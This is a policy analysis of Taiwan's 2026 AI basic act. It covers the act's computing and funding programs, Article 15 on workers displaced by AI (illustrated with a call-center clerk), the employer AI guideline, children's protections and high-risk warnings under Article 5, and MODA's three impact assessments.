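The largest program is the AI New Ten Major Construction plan, which the cabinet approved in 2026. Premier Cho Jung-tai told the national strategy committee in June that the plan would cost more than NT$130 billion over four years, SETN reported. The money is for computing power, sovereign AI, applications and talent. The plan's name recalls the infrastructure projects that industrialized Taiwan in the 1970s.

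Chan Fang-kuan, a deputy head of the National Development Council, the government's planning agency, said in a speech that the plan brings together existing AI policies (王苡蘋, 2026, *從半導體強國邁向智慧科技國家*). It is therefore unclear how much of the NT$130 billion is new money. The plan also covers silicon photonics (moving data with light), quantum technology and robots, and aims to raise the share of manufacturers using AI from about 20% to 50% by 2028.

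### Computing power

The government wants to raise public computing capacity from 124 to 449 petaflops by 2028. One petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second. Taiwan's total capacity, including private machines, was 208.6 petaflops in 2025, according to Chan, about twice the NSTC's figure for November 2024. Taiwan's world ranking still slipped from 11th to 13th because other countries were also building quickly.

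The 2028 target has little to do with the act. In November 2024 the NSTC was already planning to reach 480 petaflops by 2029 through two supercomputer projects, of 280 and 200 petaflops. The two targets may not count exactly the same machines, but the 2028 target is consistent with the 2024 plan.

Public money alone will not meet demand for computing power. Chuang (2026) explains in *Taiwan eases investment rules for AI center infrastructure projects* that budgets are limited and that a government cannot easily profit from running AI computing infrastructure. On 15 April 2026, MODA therefore invited companies to build, own and operate AI computing centers, and offered tax incentives. Three companies applied and two qualified. The ministry scheduled public hearings for July on their proposals, and the government had eased the investment rules by September.

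Electricity may be a tighter constraint than money. The economics ministry expected AI to add about 2 gigawatts of demand by 2028, and the head of the state power company said in 2024 that the company would not approve large AI data centers north of Taoyuan, where the grid is under strain. The Control Yuan thought the ministry's forecast might be too low.

People also disagree about whether the computers need to be in Taiwan. AmCham Taiwan objects that agencies and regulated industries often keep data and computing inside the country even when no law requires it. It argues that this raises costs and makes systems more vulnerable in a war than spreading them across several regions would. Its members include companies that would benefit from a looser policy, but its point about war is a serious one for Taiwan. Li Yuh-jye, a researcher at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, has suggested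 a compromise in which half the money goes to equipment and half to cloud services, which are easier to keep up to date.

### What began before the act

Dates in the Control Yuan's report and MODA's report to the legislature show how much of this work was under way before the act passed:

| Measure | Before the act | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft data act | Public consultation from June 2025 | Under cabinet review |
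| Public supercomputers | Plan for 480 petaflops by 2029 | Target of 449 petaflops by 2028 |
| AI chips that companies can borrow | 40 chips in a pool set up in 2024 | Expansion to 140 planned |
| State fund for AI and digital startups | NT$10 billion over ten years, approved in August 2024 | About NT$76 million committed to six investments by February |
| Tax relief for private computing centers | MODA's proposal of November 2025 | Finance ministry announcement in March |

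The headline sums can be misleading, since the startup fund had committed less than 1% of its money a year after it began taking applications. The chip pool has achieved more with fewer resources, helping 186 companies develop 266 models and services by the end of 2025.

The act did not necessarily cause the Ten Major Construction plan or the invitation to private computing centers, though both came after it. At the June committee meeting, Cho listed the construction plan among the government's policy achievements and the act among its legal ones. The act turns support that a cabinet could previously drop at will into a continuing, though loosely worded, statutory duty.

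The funding provisions also require a yearly public report on performance. It is unclear whether the government has published one. By early December 2026 the act had been in force for less than 11 months, so the first report may not be due until 2027. A useful report would have to separate new spending from renamed older programs and compare money spent with money announced.

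## Workers, skills and the protection of children

The act mainly offers training to people whose work AI changes, and the construction plan that pays for supercomputers also pays for this training. Article 15 covers workers, Article 7 covers education, and the second paragraph of Article 5 covers children.

### What Article 15 requires

The first of Article 15's three short paragraphs requires the government to "actively use" AI to secure workers' rights, according to the official text from Taiwan's Presidential Office. This paragraph presents AI as a tool for protecting workers and does not mention the harm it might do them. Labor inspectors could carry out this requirement, for example, by using software to search payroll records for unpaid overtime.

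The labor ministry held a workshop on 4 November at which officials from several Asia-Pacific economies compared ways to use AI to spot hazards and prevent accidents at work (報新聞, *勞動部辦APEC工作坊 6經濟體交流AI預防職場風險經驗*, 2026). Deputy labor minister Lee Chien-hung also warned about surveillance, personal data and automated decisions, and called for human decision-making and oversight. Article 15 does not mention those problems, so workers have to rely on the general principles in Article 4.

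The second paragraph requires the government to close the skill gaps that AI causes, raise participation in the workforce, protect economic security and uphold decent work. The act does not define decent work, a term from the International Labour Organization that covers fair pay, security and a voice at work.

Under the third paragraph, the government must help people who lose their jobs through the use of AI to find work suited to their abilities. This is the firmest of the three duties, because a ministry that offered these people nothing would clearly breach it. The reference to abilities should stop a job center from sending people to work they cannot do, but it could also justify steering them into worse jobs than the ones they lost.

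Article 15 puts no duty on employers. They don't have to consult staff before introducing AI, retrain them, or pay toward finding them new jobs. The article also sets no test for whether AI caused a job loss and creates no separate benefit for people who lose work to it.

### A chatbot replaces a call-center clerk

A telecom company might introduce a chatbot, find that it needs fewer people and dismiss a 50-year-old clerk who has answered calls there for eight years.

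Under the Labor Standards Act, a company may dismiss staff when a change in the nature of its business requires fewer workers and it has no other suitable post for them. Courts have interpreted this ground to include changes in technology. Before dismissing a clerk with eight years of service, for example, the company must look for another position for the clerk and give 30 days' notice. Under the Labor Pension Act, it also owes half a month's average pay for each year of service, or four months' pay in this case.

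The clerk can then claim unemployment benefit, which under the Employment Insurance Act is 60% of the insured wage for up to six months, or nine months for people aged 45 or over. To qualify, the clerk must have at least a year of recent coverage and register with a public job center, which first tries to find them work or training. The legislature amended the act on 13 November 2026 to remove the rule that people over 65 could not join, according to 鉅亨網's *#勞動部 新聞* (2026).

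None of these rights depends on AI. The clerk would also have them if the company had cut jobs because it was losing customers.

Article 15 adds a duty to help the clerk find work, but job centers already help anyone who registers. In practice, the article gives the labor ministry a basis for special programs and politicians a provision to cite when the ministry does too little.

If a program were open only to people displaced by AI, the lack of a test for whether AI caused a job loss would start to matter. A telecom company that replaced a clerk with a chatbot might call the dismissal a reorganization. Or the clerk might work for a contractor that lost its contract when the telecom company bought the chatbot, so the clerk's own employer never used AI. The simplest solution is to offer the same help to everyone who loses a job.

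### Training, certification and schools

On 1 December 2026 the labor ministry raised its maximum subsidy for AI courses to 80%, as 鍾 (2026) reports in *企業人力資源提升計畫 AI與淨零課程補助加碼至最高80%*. The change applies to two programs that help companies train their staff, one of them for small firms. The telecom company could have used such a subsidy to prepare the clerk for another post, but it does not help someone who has already been dismissed.

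Local governments also have duties here, since Article 2 makes them authorities for the act. Kaohsiung city councilor Cheng Meng-ju cited this in September when demanding that the city's labor bureau produce an AI worker transition plan within three months. 報新聞's *AI改變企業徵才條件 鄭孟洳要求高雄勞工局3個月內提出「AI勞工轉型方案」* (2026) reports that the bureau had counted seven AI-related courses since 2024, and that 92% of participants in one course, on marketing and data analysis, found work within three months. Cheng welcomed the figure but objected that the bureau did not know what jobs participants had taken or whether they used their AI skills. Cheng also asked for evening and weekend courses so that people could retrain before losing their jobs. The bureau's head promised to work on the proposals.

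王苡蘋 reports a national target of 400,000 AI training and recruitment places by 2028. The figure counts places (人次) rather than people, so someone who takes three courses may count three times. It combines school programs, industry training and recruitment from abroad, and is a poor guide to how many displaced workers will get help.

MODA has also issued guidelines for certifying AI talent. Version 3.0 added knowledge of AI governance and the ability to work with AI, according to Chung. CNA reports that MODA wants a common standard for employers, job sites and training providers, covering both people who use AI tools and people who build models. A certificate could help the clerk show employers a new skill, if they recognize it.

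Article 7 requires continuing education in AI and ethics in schools, industry, society and public agencies. The main program for schools is the AI Talent Ark, which is meant to train teachers and create places to learn with AI. Premier Cho wants primary and secondary teachers to use AI in lessons and assessment and to teach pupils to use it responsibly.

Women took only 36% of the 3,010 places in MODA's 2025 digital skills courses, according to the minutes of its gender equality committee, *性別平等專案小組 115 年度第 1 次會議紀錄* (2026). Yet women work disproportionately in services, where automation is likely to have a more direct effect.

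### Evidence on jobs

There is little hard evidence on how AI has affected jobs in Taiwan. Digital minister Lin Yi-jing said in July that AI was disrupting the global job market and hitting some white-collar jobs first, but this was not a finding about Taiwan. The labor ministry's December count found 2,620 workers on reduced hours, more than 90% of them in manufacturing. That count covers people who still have jobs, so it would not include clerks who had lost theirs to AI.

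In early 2026, MODA asked experts to score 18 possible harms of AI for each of three impact assessments, which covered human rights, gender (*AI 應用發展性別影響評估報告*, 2026) and children (*AI 應用發展兒少影響評估報告*, 2026). Lost work or income ranked 16th or lower in all three. Some experts still saw a long-term structural problem, and the human rights assessment lists customer service among the jobs that companies may automate. The low ranking is weak evidence that few jobs are at risk, because MODA drew its respondents mainly from law, child welfare, gender equality, technology and industry, and did not list labor economics among their fields.

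New jobs may not suit the people who lose old ones. Employers in Kaohsiung had the greatest shortages of workers in algorithm development, software design, smart manufacturing, automatic control and information management. A call-center clerk is unlikely to qualify for most of these jobs after a short course.

### The employer AI guideline

The labor ministry's employer AI guideline should address some of what Article 15 leaves out. Hou Yi-hsiu, a deputy digital minister, said in October that it would cover AI that screens applicants, appraises or monitors staff, or helps choose whom to dismiss, according to 林承志's *侯宜秀預告職場AI指引，招募、監控與資遣列入規畫* (2026). Hou called it a set of principles for companies to turn into internal policies, with no penalties for now.

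Hou expected the guideline in October, but it was delayed. On 2 December labor minister Hung Sun-han told legislators that the ministry would publish it with MODA in the middle of the month, and an official specified 15 December. 報新聞's *薪資揭露修法草案年底前公布 勞動部AI指引12月中出爐* (2026) reports that stakeholders were still confirming the text. The guideline will follow MODA's risk classification framework, and Hung expects to revise it as the technology changes.

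At the same meeting, legislator Lin Shu-fen warned that companies already use AI for the first screening of job applicants. Biased training data and unclear criteria could lead to discrimination by race, sex or age, and employers could also use AI to watch their staff. Lin asked the ministry to keep reviewing the guideline after publication, and the committee adopted the proposal as a resolution.

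The guideline carries no penalties, but the Employment Service Act already bans discrimination based on age, sex, disability and other listed characteristics, with fines of NT$300,000 to NT$1.5 million. It also bars employers from demanding private information unrelated to the job, which can include credit records, genetic tests and plans to have children. If the telecom company's software had picked the clerk for dismissal because of age, the clerk could complain under this law. The discrimination would be hard to prove, so the guideline will help most if it gets employers to explain how they use AI and record who reviewed the result.

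The views of unions and employers are harder to find. Taiwanese unions and companies attended the November workshop with two international union federations, but 報新聞 does not report a position from any Taiwanese union or employer group. Unions have reason to want binding rules, since workers cannot enforce a guideline, while employers have reason to prefer principles they can adapt to their own business. Cheng took a middle position in Kaohsiung, asking the city to start with companies that volunteer and have them consider retraining affected staff or moving them to suitable posts.

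### Children's best interests and high-risk products

The second paragraph of Article 5 requires the government to take the best interests of children and young people as its principle. This idea comes from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which Taiwan made part of its domestic law in 2014. The paragraph also requires clear cautions or warnings on AI products and systems that a central sector authority, after consulting MODA, designates as high-risk.

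The two rules share a sentence, and it is unclear whether the warnings are required only for products that affect children. MODA's children's assessment discusses the duty to warn in connection with AI used around children. The risk classification framework applies the duty to every high-risk application, which fits the text better because the second rule does not mention children. The framework also fills a gap in the act by telling sector authorities to require the businesses they supervise to attach the warnings.

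No ministry was publicly known to have designated a product as high-risk by early December 2026. The framework itself designates none, and MODA presents the harms in its appendix as examples. So, as far as is known, no product has to carry a warning under Article 5 yet.

### A companion chatbot for teenagers

An app might act as a friend, remember what users tell it and message them when they haven't used it for a while. Many of its users could be 14 or 15, and some could talk to it about self-harm.

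A government body first has to take responsibility for the app. The health ministry could do so because the app offers emotional support, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) could do so because the app is a digital service. Article 5 does not specify which of them should act, so each could wait for the other.

Whichever ministry takes the case must judge the app's risk without counting existing safeguards. If the app could seriously endanger life or basic rights, the ministry must treat it as high-risk under the framework. The framework lists emotional dependence as a risk, and its appendix gives content that encourages self-harm as an example of serious harm to life. The app would therefore probably count as high-risk.

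The direct result under Article 5 would be a warning, which may do little for a teenager who already knows the friend is a machine. The framework also mentions stronger measures, such as safety reviews before release and outside audits. The best-interests principle is a reason to use them, but making them compulsory would need a basis in another law. Taiwan's existing child protection, privacy and criminal laws apply in the meantime.

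A ban would also have drawbacks. The children's assessment cites a 2025 Child Welfare League Foundation survey of distressed teenagers who had sought help. Of these, 46.5% tended to turn to generative AI, compared with 41.1% for school counselors and 30.4% for mental health professionals. Some experts thought chatbots could give socially isolated children a first source of support, while others feared that they would replace friends and professional care. An app that recognizes a crisis and directs the user to a counselor may therefore serve a child's best interests better than no app.

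### The three impact assessments

The legislature requested the assessments in a resolution that it adopted alongside the bill but that is not part of the statute. The resolution gave the government three months from the bill's passage, and MODA's *AI Impact Assessment* page lists 22 March 2026 as the assessments' release date.

MODA worked with the NSTC, the education and health ministries and other agencies, and consulted 30 experts. It received 38 valid questionnaires from experts and agencies. Respondents scored each possible harm from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and MODA multiplied the two averages. For children, deepfake impersonation and sexual extortion scored 4.40 for likelihood and 4.23 for impact, giving about 18.6 out of 25.

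| Assessment | Highest-ranked risks | Suggestions from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Deepfake fraud and extortion; algorithms that push content; unsuitable AI-generated content | Oversight of companion chatbots, deepfake tools and automated grading; personalized feeds off by default for minors |
| Human rights | Easier cyberattacks; illegal or harmful content; deepfakes | Real human judgment in decisions on benefits and credit; bias checks before release |
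| Gender | Deepfakes; AI messages used for harassment and fraud; content involving gender-based violence | Information from vendors on the gender balance of training data; human review in hiring |

Experts also wanted better ways to complain about almost every risk to children. On human rights, they warned that human review can become a formality when staff accept whatever the system flags. MODA states that none of the suggestions is government policy or a commitment.

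MODA admits that it ran out of time to consult the people affected, including children and those who care for them, and that its experts did not fully cover disadvantaged groups. The schedule allowed only four days for drafting the reports. MODA also cautions that the scores record expert opinion rather than measured risk and should not be used alone to set priorities.

The ranking is also a poor guide to where new rules are needed. Deepfakes scored high in all three assessments, but the legislature had already amended four laws in 2023 to deal with digital sexual violence, including the removal of sexual images altered with AI. Overreliance on chatbots ranked only seventh for children, although the law on companion apps is less developed. A permanent assessment process, which MODA has said it is considering, could examine such gaps and include children's views.

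### Other vulnerable groups

Children are the only vulnerable group the act names. Older people, people with disabilities, Indigenous peoples and rural residents must rely on the principle of fairness and the aim of digital equality, meaning equal access to technology and its benefits. Under the fairness principle, the government should avoid algorithmic bias "as far as possible", and AI should not produce discriminatory results for particular groups. The best-interests rule, which requires officials to put children first, has no equivalent for these other groups.

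The human rights assessment found that disadvantaged groups that the act does not mention may be more exposed to AI's risks because they have less access to information. The framework partly makes up for this omission by directing ministries to consider the vulnerability of disadvantaged groups when judging how serious a harm is.

Customers may be affected too, since an older caller who speaks mainly Taiwanese may not be able to explain a billing problem to the telecom company's chatbot. The sector authority could cite digital equality and fairness when urging the company to keep a telephone line staffed by people, but it would need a rule under telecom or consumer law to make this compulsory.
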